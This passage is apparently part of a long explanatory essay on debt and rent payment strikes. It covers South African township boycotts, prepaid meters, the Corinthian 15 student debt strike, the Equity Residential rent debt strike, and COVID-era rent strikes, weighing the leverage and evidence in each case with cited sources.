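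New York's experience gives some support to the landlords' argument. Lawson and Johnson describe a Rand Corporation study which found that owners abandoned an average of 38,000 flats a year in the late 1960s, up from 15,000 earlier in the decade. Rand blamed much of the decay on a gap between controlled rents and the cost of proper maintenance. The city official who commissioned the study already sympathised with this view, so tenants had some reason to be suspicious. Still, owners who expect to lose money on a building indefinitely may well stop maintaining it, and a strike puts little pressure on an owner who is ready to abandon the building.

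Letting every tenant withhold rent over one bad flat could also be disproportionate. An owner with 500 flats might lose most of a month's income over a single broken heater. Legislators could limit this loss by ending the right to withhold as soon as the owner made the repair. A bargaining rule based on what tenants can afford would be harder to fix, because landlords could avoid it by choosing richer tenants.

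The two sides disagree most sharply about escrow. Tenants who can't afford an 80% rent increase can't deposit it in escrow, but a building still needs money during a strike. As a compromise, strikers could deposit only their old rent, which an administrator could spend on taxes and repairs, much as under Article 7-A, though the lender might still have to wait for payment. The Metropolitan Council on Housing opposed Article 7-A for years, mainly because it could put tenants in the position of evicting one another. It changed its mind after some tenants refused to contribute while their neighbours spent their own rent on repairs for the whole building.

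## Refusing to pay the state: township boycotts in apartheid South Africa

New York State bargained with Co-op City's residents partly because it needed their payments to pay its bondholders. Local councils in South Africa's townships, the segregated districts where apartheid law made black city dwellers live, depended even more heavily on residents' payments. From 1984, residents withheld those payments for years, and many councils collapsed.

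### Why the councils depended on rent

Black South Africans could not vote for the national government. In the early 1980s it offered them elected township councils instead, called Black Local Authorities, which had to raise most of their own money. The councils owned the houses but had few shops or factories to tax, according to the South African History Archive's *Against Black Local Authorities*, so they relied on rent and the profits of official beerhalls. A 1986 investigation of the boycotts in the magazine *Work In Progress*, coordinated by Karen Jochelson, includes figures for the Orange-Vaal Development Board, a state body that ran townships south of Johannesburg. In 1983–84 the board got 65% of its income from rents, 9% from lodgers' and hostel permits, and 12% from selling liquor and sorghum beer.

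Most of this "rent" was a charge for water, sewerage, roads and other services, and the charge for the house itself was low. Some residents were paying for services they didn't have. In Tumahole, a township in the Orange Free State, residents had paid for sewerage since 1979, but work on it began only in 1985.

Average rents in the townships of the Vaal Triangle, an industrial area south of Johannesburg, rose from R11.87 a month in 1977 to R62.56 at the start of 1984. In mid-1984 the Lekoa Town Council, elected on a turnout of 14.7%, decided to raise rents by up to R5.90. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, set up after apartheid to investigate human rights abuses, calls this a 56% increase, but R5.90 on R62.56 is about 9%. Work In Progress reports that rents rose by 56% between 1980 and 1985, while black incomes rose by 17%.

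### How the boycott spread

Residents of Sharpeville, one of the Vaal townships, first decided to refuse only the increase, as many of Glasgow's tenants had. On 3 September 1984, people across the Vaal set out to march on the administration's offices. Police killed several protesters, and crowds killed Lekoa's deputy mayor and three other councillors. More than forty people died within a week, about 90% of them killed by police. The council withdrew the increase on 18 September, but by then residents blamed it for the deaths and had stopped paying altogether. Nobody had planned a total boycott, and most of the protest's organisers were in jail or in hiding.

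Boycotts reached the northern Orange Free State in 1985 and the Eastern Cape and the towns east of Johannesburg in 1986. *Why was Soweto Different?* (Seekings, 1988) describes how the revolt of 1984–85 largely bypassed Soweto, Johannesburg's largest township. Local organisations did not call a boycott across the whole of Soweto until June 1986. By the end of that month, the council's income from rents and service charges had fallen from R9 million to R2.6 million, according to *Rent boycotts*, a report in the anti-apartheid bulletin *Focus*.

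That is a loss of 71%. If the Orange-Vaal board had lost the same share of its rents and recovered none of it, it would have lost about 46% of its total income, according to the earlier formula.

| Date | Area | Extent | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of August 1986 | National | 48 townships, about 300,000 families | Over R250 million unpaid since September 1984 |
| August 1987 | National | No count of townships | R267 million unpaid since 1986 |
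| End of 1987 | National | At least 52 townships | No matching total |
| Early 1990 | Lekoa | Boycott in its sixth year | R125 million unpaid |
| August 1990 | Soweto | End of the boycott | Over R500 million written off |

The two national totals for arrears start from different dates, so they don't show how fast the debt grew. The government supplied the 1987 total. The figure of 52 townships comes from a survey of press reports in *Third year of rent boycotts*, a later *Focus* report. It may be too low because emergency regulations banned unauthorised reporting on the boycotts.

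### How the state tried to collect

Councils first took residents to court. Lekoa's council issued 7,500 summonses, which most residents ignored. Courts then ruled against them by default, and some people who still failed to appear had to work off jail sentences at weekends. In Tumahole, the civic association organised hundreds of residents to represent themselves in court because lawyers cost too much, and the courts became overloaded.

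The Housing Act also let councils evict a tenant at seven days' notice without going to court, but they rarely managed to. *Work In Progress* reports 27 families evicted in three Vaal townships in August 1986, while *Focus* reports 200 for the whole Vaal Triangle by the middle of that month. Officials had planned more evictions but stopped when residents threw stones and petrol bombs.

Even a completed eviction gained the council little, because it couldn't relet the house. Despite a severe housing shortage, nobody would move into an evicted family's house in Sharpeville or Boipatong, so council police had to guard empty homes. In Soweto, groups of residents took back houses after evictions. These councils often couldn't find new tenants at any rent, whereas the landlord of the hypothetical 100-flat building could hope to replace strikers with tenants who paid more.

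Evictions could also set off wider violence. On 26 August 1986 police in Soweto opened fire on residents protesting against evictions and killed at least 24 people. Attackers then killed a councillor and firebombed the homes of three others, and the remaining councillors fled the township.

Soldiers had been in the Vaal since October 1984, handing out pamphlets on why people should pay. Their presence hardened the boycott, since residents already associated it with the killings in September. By early 1988, troops and special constables were escorting rent collectors in Soweto, and some of the collectors wore masks.

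Some councils cut off services instead. In Mamelodi, near Pretoria, the council switched off electricity in some areas, but it couldn't do this widely without risking overloaded power lines and a quarrel with Escom (now Eskom), the state electricity company. Cutting off a whole area also punished any household there that was still paying. When the council stopped collecting rubbish, residents' committees collected it.

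Councils also asked employers to deduct rent from wages, as a Glasgow factor had tried to do in 1915. Employers in the Vaal refused because they didn't want the dispute to spread to their factories. In April 1986 the government introduced a bill to provide for deductions, but national business associations opposed it and the government withdrew it within a month. It tried again in 1988, this time alongside a bill restricting the right to strike.

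In Tumahole, a group set up by former vigilantes and the board's police gave children sweets and toys and urged them to persuade their parents to pay rent. In August 1986, newspapers exposed a plan to build computerised profiles of Vaal communities to find where support for the boycott was weak, and to hold weekend camps where young people would learn to argue for paying rent.

The government could replace the missing rent with subsidies. *Town councils rejected*, in *Focus*, reports that in October 1984 councillors from the towns east of Johannesburg asked a minister for money to make them less dependent on rents and service charges. By the end of the decade, the Transvaal provincial administration was keeping insolvent councils running with bridging finance. The national government taxed the whole economy, and only a tiny share of its revenue came from township rents. It could afford to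 cover the councils' losses, but subsidies could not make residents accept the councils. By September 1986, 32 community councils and three town councils had collapsed, which *Work In Progress* attributes to the boycotts.

### How residents enforced the boycott on one another

In some townships, residents debated the boycott in street and section committees. A women's organisation in Mamelodi recommended that lodgers keep paying landlords who depended on their rent, especially pensioners. Elsewhere there was much less discussion. In Jouberton, west of Johannesburg, young people commandeered a vehicle, drove around telling residents not to pay, and later confiscated their rent cards.

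Some enforcement of the boycotts was violent. In August 1986 an evicted man in Tumahole agreed to pay his arrears so that he could go home, and his house was on fire the day after he moved back in. An editorial in Work In Progress complained that young activists without a mandate had turned too readily to beatings and "necklacings", killings in which attackers put a burning tyre around the victim's neck. The magazine supported the boycotts, so it had little reason to exaggerate the violence. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission later counted assaults and deaths among the "unintended consequences" of the wider campaign against the councils.

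Soweto's council claimed that most tenants were willing to pay but were afraid to. It invited them to pay by post or at an office in central Johannesburg, where their neighbours wouldn't see them, but few did. This suggests that fear was not the main reason for the boycott there, although a family that stopped receiving eviction notices might still have aroused suspicion.

In Granovetter's model, a tenant who expects attackers to burn the homes of people who pay may have a much lower threshold for joining a boycott, and may even join one they oppose. Some of the 300,000 families who weren't paying in August 1986 may therefore have been coerced, and many others had no money, so they can't all be counted as supporters.

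The violence also made eviction a weaker threat, because after the fire in Tumahole, tenants there had reason to fear paying as well as being evicted.

### What the Soweto Accord wrote off

By the late 1980s, the boycott in Soweto had reached a deadlock. The Soweto People's Delegation, a group of community leaders, proposed a settlement that included cancelling the arrears, transferring houses to their tenants and improving services, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Black Rent Boycott Fulfills Purpose*. Residents also wanted fairer charges. *Focus* reported in *Popular resistance* that Soweto's council paid 9.7 cents per unit of electricity while Johannesburg's paid 6.9.

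The delegation and the Transvaal Provincial Administration reached the agreement now known as the Soweto Accord on 31 August 1990. According to South African History Online's *31 August 1990*, it cancelled more than R500 million in arrears, set a flat rate of R55 per home and R23 for services, and asked residents to contribute R5 to a community development fund. The same account describes the boycott as five years old, but the call to all of Soweto went out in June 1986, just over four years before the accord.

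Tenants had therefore got the creditor to give up almost all the withheld money, which few strikers achieve. After the 1994 election, the new provincial government wrote off another R1.5 billion for tenants who had refused to pay under apartheid, The Independent reported. The housing minister, Joe Slovo, told them to start paying immediately and to cover any arrears since January, but many still didn't pay.

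### Prepaid meters

With an ordinary bill, a household uses water or electricity first and pays later, but with a prepaid meter it has to buy credit first, and the supply stops when the credit runs out. The household runs up no debt for the utility to pursue. The utility also needs no judge or bailiff to cut off the supply, so a crowd can't prevent it by turning officials back, as it could at an eviction.

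Suppose 1,000 households each use R300 of electricity a month, which costs the utility R200 to supply. If they refuse to pay their bills, the utility loses R300,000 of income while still spending R200,000 on their electricity. If they refuse to buy prepaid credit, it loses only its R100,000 margin, and the households go without electricity. Prepayment makes a payment strike much more like a consumer boycott, because people can no longer keep using what they refuse to pay for. It had this effect long before landlords had software to screen tenants or prepare eviction cases.

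People who wanted to keep the supply without paying had to tamper with the meter. *Traveling Technologies* (von Schnitzler, 2013) traces how the meter came to South Africa from Britain, and how engineers kept redesigning it as township residents broke and rewired it. Von Schnitzler treats this contest as a form of politics. It was less public than a boycott, since households that bypassed their meters had good reason to keep quiet about it, while boycotters gained strength from being seen. Her *Democracy's Infrastructure* places Soweto's prepaid water meters among many attempts to end the nonpayment that began under apartheid.

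The dispute over those meters reached the Constitutional Court, South Africa's highest court. In her judgment, Justice O'Regan (2009) wrote that Soweto households were charged a flat R68.40 a month for an assumed 20 kilolitres of water, but each actually received 67 kilolitres, including leaks. Johannesburg's water company estimated that between a quarter and a third of the water it bought went to Soweto, which produced 1% of its revenue. Many residents didn't pay, but corroded pipes were also losing water.

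In 2004 the company began replacing the pipes in Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, and ended the flat rate. Residents could have a prepaid meter or a yard tap restricted to 6 kilolitres a month. Those who refused both lost their water after seven days' notice. Lindiwe Mazibuko refused a meter in March and said nobody had offered her the tap. The company cut off her water at the end of the month and reconnected it in October, after she applied for a meter. By February 2005, all but eight of Phiri's 1,771 households had accepted a meter or a yard tap.

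This near-total acceptance is weak evidence that residents approved, because the alternative was no running water. A 2006 survey that gave the city a satisfaction score of 8.11 out of 10 is better evidence that many did.

Mazibuko and four neighbours challenged both the meters and the city's free monthly allowance of 6 kilolitres per account. That is about 200 litres a day, or 25 litres each for eight people. Twenty people lived at Mazibuko's address, so they had about 10 litres each per day before someone had to buy credit.

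In 2008 the High Court ruled that the meters were unlawful and discriminatory, because the city offered residents of mainly white areas meters that let them pay after use. It ordered the city to provide each person with 50 litres of free water a day. An appeal court lowered this to 42 litres but agreed that the automatic shut-off unlawfully discontinued the supply. In October 2009 the Constitutional Court overturned both decisions. It found the free allowance reasonable and held that the shut-off only suspended the supply until the resident bought credit or the next month's free water arrived. Activists for social and economic rights were dismayed, according to ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others*.

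### Who owes money for electricity now

Eskom supplies most of Soweto directly, and residents there still owe it billions. According to IOL's *Eskom writes off R5.3 billion of Soweto's R13 billion electricity debt* (2021), their debt fell from R12.8 billion to R7.5 billion in the year to March 2021, mainly because Eskom wrote off R5.3 billion that was too old to enforce and reversed R3.3 billion of interest. Eskom expected to collect only R536 million of the remaining debt. Customers were paying about a fifth of what they were billed.

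Municipalities, which buy electricity from Eskom and resell it, now have much larger debts. Inglesi-Lotz (2026) reports in *South Africa's Power Utility Eskom Wants to Cut Electricity to Municipalities* that Eskom announced in March 2026 that it would cut off 14 of them, which together owed more than R110 billion ($6.5 billion). She argues that disconnection would make it harder for municipalities to collect from their own customers. Residents who pay would also lose power along with those who don't, the same problem Mamelodi's council had in the 1980s.

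In April 2026, residents of a hostel in Diepkloof, Soweto, spent days without electricity because the city had not paid a bill of nearly R20 million, according to *We had not paid Eskom* (Naidoo, 2026). *Eskom warns Johannesburg on R5.2 billion debt overdue* (Mokwena, 2026) reports that Eskom threatened the following month to reduce or cut the city's supply over R5.2 billion in arrears, complaining that the city collected money from residents without passing on Eskom's share. The city has since paid, according to Bizcommunity's *Jozi makes power play and settles more than R5bn Eskom debt*.

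Eskom has also tried to change how municipalities pay. By May 2026, nine had agreed to contracts that can let Eskom collect directly from their customers. Eskom also planned to put municipalities themselves on prepaid terms, but nothing had come of that by 21 September, according to Slabbert (2026) in *Are Eskom's solutions for municipal debt faltering?*.

### Protest, poverty or habit

The Helen Suzman Foundation's *How can we afford rubbish removal and better street lights?* (2000) argues that South African cities would have faced a payment crisis even without apartheid, but that the boycotts gave people a moral reason for not paying that outlasted the government they opposed. Officials often blame household arrears on a "culture of non-payment" left over from the boycotts, an explanation the paper calls partial and misleading.

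Soweto's water losses offer some support for the idea of habit. They were far higher than in other poor areas with the same flat-rate charges, such as Alexandra and Orange Farm. But Soweto's corroded pipes could explain part of the difference, and Alexandra had also held a rent boycott.

Prepaid meters give clearer evidence of poverty, because households that could pay would have little reason to sit in the dark. In Merafong, a gold-mining municipality west of Johannesburg, reporters found homes with working connections but no lights on, because residents had used up their credit and the 50 free kilowatt-hours that registered poor households receive each month (Molelekwa, 2026, *Connected but in the dark*). Researchers call this "self-disconnection". Merafong owes Eskom R1.8 billion, all of it built up since 2015. Over roughly the same period, the price Eskom charges municipalities rose from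 74 to 184 cents per kilowatt-hour, which explains more of that debt than a habit of non-payment from the 1980s could.

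## Student, medical and rent debt strikes from Strike Debt to the Corinthian 15

Unlike township residents, who could discuss a boycott with neighbours who owed the same council, American borrowers live far apart and rarely know who else owes their lender. In November 2011, two months after the Occupy Wall Street protest against inequality began in New York, some of its participants asked student borrowers to pledge to stop repaying once a million people had signed. Only a few thousand did. In 2012, Occupy activists formed Strike Debt to organise people around every kind of household debt, though its best-known project did not involve a strike.

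### How the Rolling Jubilee bought debt

When bills go unpaid for months, hospitals, like lenders, often sell them to collection firms. A firm might pay $300 for $10,000 of medical bills because it expects to collect from only a few of the patients.

Strike Debt launched the Rolling Jubilee in November 2012 to buy debts in this market and cancel them. It raised about $700,000 from donors and cancelled nearly $32 million of debt, mostly medical bills and private student loans, at about two cents per dollar.

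This was charity rather than a strike, because nobody withheld a payment or made a demand. The hospital in the example above gets $300 whether the buyer plans to collect the debt or forgive it, so it has no new reason to treat the next patient differently. If donors bought much more debt, they might even push up its price, which would reward the sellers.

But the purchases also helped activists find people to organise. The Rolling Jubilee bought and cancelled $3.5 million of private loans owed by students of Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain, as David Dayen reported in The American Prospect in 2022. This gave organisers contact details for thousands of students. Most of them also had federal loans, which the Rolling Jubilee could not buy because the government doesn't sell unpaid student loans the way hospitals sell old bills. By then, Strike Debt's organisers had founded the Debt Collective,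 a union for debtors, which took up the issue of the federal loans.

### The Corinthian 15

At its peak in 2010, Corinthian enrolled more than 110,000 students at 105 campuses, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Education Department Approves $5.8 Billion Group Discharge to Cancel all Remaining Loans*. It misled students about how many graduates found jobs and whether other colleges would accept its credits. Some of its final exams involved playing board games. Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, sued Corinthian in 2013. The company sold most of its campuses the following year and closed the rest in April 2015.

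The Debt Collective contacted former students through Facebook, where they had been finding one another. Early in 2015, fifteen of them met in San Francisco to consider their options. They had little hope of clearing student loans through bankruptcy, and their enrolment agreements kept them from bringing a class action. A settlement had promised $480 million of relief on Corinthian's private loans but none on the federal loans. Dayen notes, however, that most of the private loans were already in default and considered uncollectible.

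The fifteen announced that they would not repay. Most were already in default, according to *I Went on Strike to Cancel My Student Debt and Won* by Ann Bowers, one of the strikers. The strike later grew to about 100 people.

The strikers also had a legal argument, because a provision called borrower defense to repayment let students whose college had defrauded them ask the Education Department to cancel their federal loans. The department had received five claims in twenty years and had no application form, so the Debt Collective designed one with lawyers' help and put it online. Dayen reports 1,000 claims within months, while Bowers remembers thousands by the spring of 2015. In March, strikers went to Washington and handed hundreds of applications to Ted Mitchell, the department's under secretary.

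Relief came slowly. The department made each student prove a specific injury, although it had already found that Corinthian had misled students across the country. Bowers learned in 2017 that the department was cancelling her loans. But after Donald Trump took office that year, the department stopped processing claims and left more than 50,000 pending, according to *Attorney General Bonta* (2022) from the California Attorney General's Office. Betsy DeVos, Trump's education secretary, rewrote the rule so that almost nobody could win full relief.

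California sued the department in 2017 for withholding the relief it had promised. Legal aid lawyers brought two more cases for borrowers, *Calvillo v. DeVos* and *Vara v. DeVos*. Their first win was for borrowers in Massachusetts.

In June 2022, under President Joe Biden, the Education Department cancelled all remaining federal loans for Corinthian's students. The discharge covered $5.8 billion owed by 560,000 people, or about $10,400 each. Borrowers did not have to apply, and those who still had a balance would also get back what they had already paid.

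### How much credit the strike deserves

Each group involved gives itself a central role in winning the discharge. The California Attorney General's Office calls it the culmination of its own decade-long legal battle. Bowers attributes it to debtors' organising rather than the Biden administration's goodwill. The lawyers share more of the credit. The Project on Predatory Student Lending's *How Corinthian Students Won a $6B Loan Cancellation Battle* credits the strikers with helping to establish borrower defense as a way to cancel loans.

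California's investigation under Harris started two years before the strike and supplied much of the evidence of fraud. In 2016 the state won a $1.1 billion judgment against Corinthian. The company was bankrupt by then and could not pay students back, but the state's findings helped the Education Department treat all the students as victims of the same fraud.

The strike probably mattered most in 2015. Corinthian's students had been entitled to make claims for years, and investigators had been looking into the company since at least 2010, yet almost nobody filed until the Debt Collective publicised the rule and provided a form. The department attributed the surge to "a building debt activism movement as well as the notoriety of Corinthian's collapse". Rohit Chopra, then the student loan ombudsman at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, told Dayen that the strike did more than anything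 else to change the debate about student loans in Washington. He had advised the strikers, so he wasn't neutral, but he was well placed to see how officials reacted.

After 2017, the strike had much less effect. The strikers still refused to pay and the evidence of fraud was as strong as before, but DeVos's department would not grant the relief. Lawsuits kept the claims pending until voters elected a president whose officials would grant them. Without that change, most of the 560,000 borrowers would probably have waited much longer.

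Some accounts give the strike too much credit. Truthout's *Tenants Launch US's First Ever Rent Debt Strike Against Corporate Landlord* describes the Corinthian strike and then cites the $188.8 billion of student debt relief that the Biden administration had approved by 2025. Much of that relief had little to do with fraud. When the total stood at $25 billion in June 2022, borrower defense and college closures accounted for $7.9 billion, while programmes for disabled borrowers and public service workers together accounted for about $15.8 billion.

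### Why the government could do without the payments

The money strikers withheld was too little to explain the discharge. Nathan Hornes, one of the original fifteen, had borrowed more than $60,000. If 100 strikers had each owed $60,000, their debts would have totaled $6 million, about 0.1% of what the department later cancelled. Most had stopped paying before the strike, so it cost the government even less.

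The government could also take the money back later by garnishing wages. At the 15% limit, someone with $3,000 a month of disposable pay would lose $450 a month, enough to repay the $40,000 that Bowers owed in about seven and a half years, ignoring interest. The Treasury can also take up to 15% of a retired borrower's Social Security benefit as long as $750 a month remains, a floor that has not risen since 1996, according to Money Talks News' *Dubbed ‘Politically Insane’ Before the Midterms, but Now It May Happen Anyway* (2026).

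Co-op City's strikers had leverage over a state agency that needed their payments to pay its bondholders. The federal government pays its bondholders mainly from taxes and new borrowing, so student borrowers can't push it towards default by refusing to pay.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided an unplanned test of this. From March 2020 to October 2023, the government suspended payments and charged no interest on the student loans it held. Organisers could hardly hope to sustain a strike that large for so long. The pause was expensive for taxpayers, but the government kept lending to new students throughout.

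The pause encouraged activists because it showed that the government could manage without the payments. But that also suggests that withholding them would put little financial pressure on the government. Borrowers could not strike during the pause because they had no payments to withhold.

### The defeat of broad cancellation

In August 2022, two months after the Corinthian discharge, Biden announced a plan to cancel up to $10,000 of federal student debt for most borrowers, and up to $20,000 for those who had received grants for low-income students. Bowers had told Dayen that such a plan would not have been possible without the strike. But in June 2023 the Supreme Court struck the plan down by six votes to three. The administration had relied on a law that lets the education secretary waive or modify student aid rules in an emergency, and the Court held that the law did not authorise cancelling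 about $430 billion of debt.

Corinthian's students could use borrower defense, which was written for cases like theirs. Most student borrowers can't show that their college defrauded them, so they need Congress to pass a law or the courts to read an existing one generously. The Los Angeles Times' *Student loan borrowers in default may see wages garnished in 2026* (2026) reports that courts eventually stopped Biden's other attempts at broad forgiveness too.

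Courts also blocked SAVE, a repayment plan that had cut some borrowers' monthly bills to zero, and the Trump administration ended it. In July 2026, borrowers on the plan began receiving notices that they had 90 days to choose another. Constance Jordan, a 70-year-old psychiatric nurse practitioner, had been paying $800 a month. Her best alternative would cost $3,900, according to The Nation's *What Happens When 8 Million People Lose Their Student Loan Repayment Plan?*.

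### Student debtors in late 2026

In June 2025, 5.3 million student loan borrowers were in default, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin starts sending notices to student loan borrowers in default*. A year later, about 9.3 million were. The default rate was 15% in the states where it was lowest, such as Massachusetts and Utah, and more than a quarter in Mississippi, Louisiana and New Mexico, according to Stateline's *Collections are coming for millions of student loans in default* (2026).

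The Treasury took over the student loan portfolio in late September 2026, and private collectors might start work as soon as November, according to Geo News' *Student loan defaulters could see wages, benefits seized starting November* (2026). Black Enterprise's *Student Loan Borrowers Can Stop Wage Garnishment, Here's How* (2026) reports that an Education Department spokesperson denied reports of the planned collections. A financial adviser interviewed by Blake worried that collectors could earn more from borrowers who stayed in default than from those who got out.

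One person familiar with the plans reportedly said that resuming collections before the November midterm elections "would be politically insane". If officials shared this view, millions of defaulters gained time because they could vote, even though they had not organised a strike. The delay cost taxpayers an estimated $5 billion, a figure Geo News attributes to Marc Goldwein of the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends in a year.

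Goldwein objects to "cancelling student debt for people who just don't want to pay". His objection is hard to apply to Corinthian's students, who didn't get the education they had borrowed for. It is stronger against cancelling everyone's loans, because taxpayers who never went to college would bear part of the cost. Even then, many borrowers in default can't afford to pay.

In November 2026, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Debt Collective joined about 20 groups in urging the party's leaders to press for another pause on student loan payments, according to Common Dreams' *200,000+ Demand Incoming Dem Majority 'Step Up for Student Debtors'* (2026). A separate petition for a pause had 209,359 signatures, equal to about 0.5% of federal student borrowers, and signers did not commit to stop paying. A pause would let borrowers stop paying without going into default, which a strike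 cannot guarantee. But Trump could veto it, and the Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, previously backed a law that kept Biden from extending the pandemic pause.

Borrowers can also leave default individually, for example through rehabilitation, which generally requires nine affordable monthly payments. For many people this is a better choice than waiting for a strike that may never happen, but it reduces the number of potential strikers.

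### The rent debt strike against Equity Residential

On 1 October 2025, nine former tenants of Equity Residential, one of the largest landlords in the United States, announced that they would not pay the rent and fees the company said they owed. The Debt Collective organised the strike and called it the first of its kind in the country.

It saw rent debt as a large source of potential leverage. A Truthout essay by its organisers estimates that 5.7 million American households owe nearly $15 billion in rent, or about $2,600 each. The essay proposes finding the corporate landlords owed the most rent and organising their tenants together.

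The nine strikers owed very different amounts. Paige Gresty said the company kept her deposit and sent her to a collection agency over another $195. The journalist Michael Friedrich reported in The American Prospect that Dani Long and Angel Speed owed more than $51,000 after a dispute over leaks, broken elevators and fees, and were living in their car.

Two sisters, Tay'Laur and Tay'Leah Paige, missed one month's rent of $3,400 in July 2023, after strikes in the film and television industry cost Tay'Leah her job. By the time they left in August 2024, they owed nearly $50,000, according to Vox's *The end of rent debt?*. Late fees and court costs added to the debt, but most of it was probably rent for the months they stayed, since thirteen months' rent would have been $44,200. The city had approved about six months of rental assistance, worth roughly $20,000, but their landlord, Equity Residential,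 would not accept it.

The company said it "categorically denies" the strikers' allegations. Its spokesperson, Marty McKenna, told Friedrich that it itemised its charges clearly, disclosed its utility billing in leases and had worked hard to help tenants during the pandemic. He would not discuss individual cases with Vox but called eviction "a last resort and an inefficient way to recover rent".

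These strikers had less leverage than tenants who still live in the building, because Equity Residential had already got their flats back and could let them to someone else. If each of the nine had owed $50,000, the total would have been $450,000, about a month's rent on 130 flats like the Paiges'. The company owned more than 84,000 flats. The strikers hoped instead that bad publicity would worry shareholders and that regulators would find the debts unlawful. It was a difficult time to seek help from regulators, because the Trump administration had sharply reduced enforcement by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (National Consumer Law Center, *September 30, 2025 — Featured News*, 2025). State attorneys general could still act.

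The Debt Collective built an online form for people who were not ready to strike, as it had in the Corinthian campaign. *The Landlord Reporting and Rent Debt Tool* produces letters that dispute a debt with collectors, credit bureaus and regulators. The organisers argue that if thousands of people send these letters, collecting rent debt will become more expensive, because a collector generally has to verify a debt that someone disputes in time.

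This should work better for small debts than for large ones. Suppose a collector spends $60 to answer a dispute and expects to recover a fifth of the debt. It would lose money pursuing Gresty's $195, from which it expects $39, but it would still pursue the Paiges' $50,000, from which it expects $10,000.

Current tenants got clearer results from a separate action. In two of Equity Residential's Los Angeles buildings, they stopped paying utility bills that the company calculated by dividing a building's costs among its tenants. Truthout reports that after tenants in one building withheld payment for five months, the company acknowledged water leaks and offered credits to those who had overpaid. Friedrich reports that the company agreed to return $25,000 across the two buildings. These tenants could withhold new payments every month, and the company would have had to evict them to replace them.

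In August 2026, Equity Residential merged with its rival AvalonBay to form Vivmark Residential, which has more than 184,000 apartments, according to Vivmark Residential (2026). The Debt Collective's *Townhall* (2026) invited tenants of both companies to an online meeting in September. Neither side appears to have announced any cancellation of the nine strikers' debts. The merger makes those debts an even smaller part of the landlord's business, but it also gives organisers more tenants who share a landlord.

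### Medical debt

The Debt Collective lists "Abolish Medical Debt" among its campaigns, but no medical debt strike appears to have won anything comparable to the Corinthian discharge. Patients in the same town may owe money to different hospitals, doctors and collection agencies, so a strike against any one of them would be small. Medical bills also tend to be one-off debts, and hospitals already expect many patients not to pay them. A hospital that would otherwise sell an old bill for a few cents on the dollar loses very little when the patient refuses to pay.

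Donors have cancelled more debt than strikers have. In 2014 two former debt collection executives, inspired by the Rolling Jubilee, founded the charity RIP Medical Debt, now Undue Medical Debt, which has since bought and cancelled billions of dollars of medical bills. But the cancellations may have helped patients much less than their size suggests. In a study published in 2024, the economist Raymond Kluender and colleagues chose 83,401 people at random from a larger group of debtors, and the charity cancelled $169 million that they owed. The study found no average improvement in their mental health or access to credit. One likely reason is that many of the debts were so old that collectors had nearly given up on them.

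Changes to credit reporting could help more people refuse to pay, because damaged credit is a common penalty for an unpaid medical bill. In 2023 the three main American credit bureaus stopped listing medical debts under $500. A federal rule issued in January 2025 would have removed the rest, but a court in Texas struck it down that July.

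## Rent strikes during COVID-19 and the tenant unions that followed

In the spring of 2020, many American tenants stopped paying rent. Most could not pay because they had lost income when COVID-19 closed their workplaces. A much smaller number were on strike. Campaigners were also asking legislators to cancel rent, which would have helped both groups.

### Who stopped paying in 2020

The National Multifamily Housing Council, a trade association of apartment owners, published the most widely quoted figures on rent payments. By 5 April 2020, 69% of households in the buildings it tracked had paid at least part of that month's rent, compared with 81% at the same point in March. Most of the missing rent was late rather than refused, since about 95% of households had paid something by the end of April, compared with roughly 98% a year earlier.

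The council's figures covered about 11 million professionally managed apartments. They left out most small landlords, whose tenants tend to be poorer, and counted partial payments as payments. In Census Bureau surveys over the following year, about one in seven to one in five renters said they were behind on rent.

These figures cannot show how many people were on strike, so organisers counted pledges. By 1 May, when campaigners called for a national rent strike, well over 100,000 people had signed pledges online. Nobody checked whether they withheld rent, and many could not have paid anyway. In New York, organisers counted thousands of pledges but only dozens of buildings where neighbours had agreed to strike together. Even 200,000 striking households would have been less than half a percent of the country's renting households.

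The best-known proposal to cancel rent was a bill that Representative Ilhan Omar introduced in April 2020. It would have cancelled rent and home mortgage payments for the length of the emergency, so tenants would have owed no back rent for that period. A federal fund would have repaid landlords and lenders who accepted certain conditions. Congress did not pass it. A narrower bill in New York State would have suspended rent for 90 days for tenants who had lost income, but it also failed.

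### Moratoria and rental assistance

Governments stopped many evictions instead. From late March to late July 2020, federal law barred landlords from filing new nonpayment cases in buildings with federal subsidies or federally backed mortgages. Many states and cities passed their own moratoriums. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, halted evictions nationwide for tenants who declared that they had lost income and were paying what they could. The Supreme Court ended that order in August 2021.

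These measures postponed rent without cancelling it. A tenant who paid nothing for a year on a $1,200 flat owed $14,400 at the end. Unlike Minnesota's 1933 moratorium, the measures usually didn't require regular payments to a court in the meantime. But a striker who could afford the rent could not truthfully sign the CDC's declaration, so the order gave the least protection to people refusing to pay on principle.

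Owners with federally backed mortgages could also ask to postpone their payments, which made unpaid rent easier to withstand. Congress provided about $46.6 billion in emergency rental assistance, $25 billion in December 2020 and the rest in March 2021. Most of it went directly to landlords to cover arrears. In the earlier formula, these payments raised r, the share of withheld money an owner recovers, even when the tenant never paid.

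In Oakland, California, some tenants used the aid to bargain with their landlord. According to *Tenant Union Law*, a study of ten tenant campaigns, residents of the Ivy Hill and Alice Street complexes, which had the same landlord, asked for a rent reduction at the start of the pandemic. The landlord offered 20% off two months' rent if they paid the other 80% on time. They refused, and after the city passed a moratorium on 27 March 2020, they withheld their rent. Some strikers had not lost any income, and the union was deliberately vague about whom it represented, so the landlord could not easily tell which tenants the moratorium protected.

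California paid rental assistance to landlords, but tenants had to apply for it. The union agreed that eligible tenants would apply only as part of a settlement. The settlement covered every tenant, not just the 65 who had struck. It cut arrears by 10% for tenants who qualified for assistance and by 30% for those who didn't, who had a year to repay the rest at a minimum of $500 a month. On $10,000 of arrears, a tenant who didn't qualify still owed $7,000. For a tenant who did, the landlord could collect up to $9,000 from the assistance program.

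### What happened to evictions and arrears

Princeton University's Eviction Lab, which tracks court filings in a sample of states and cities, found that landlords filed roughly half as many eviction cases as usual while the CDC order was in force. Filings rose again after it ended. The moratoria probably account for much of the early drop, because rental assistance arrived slowly. By the end of June 2021, local programmes had paid out only about $3 billion of the first $25 billion.

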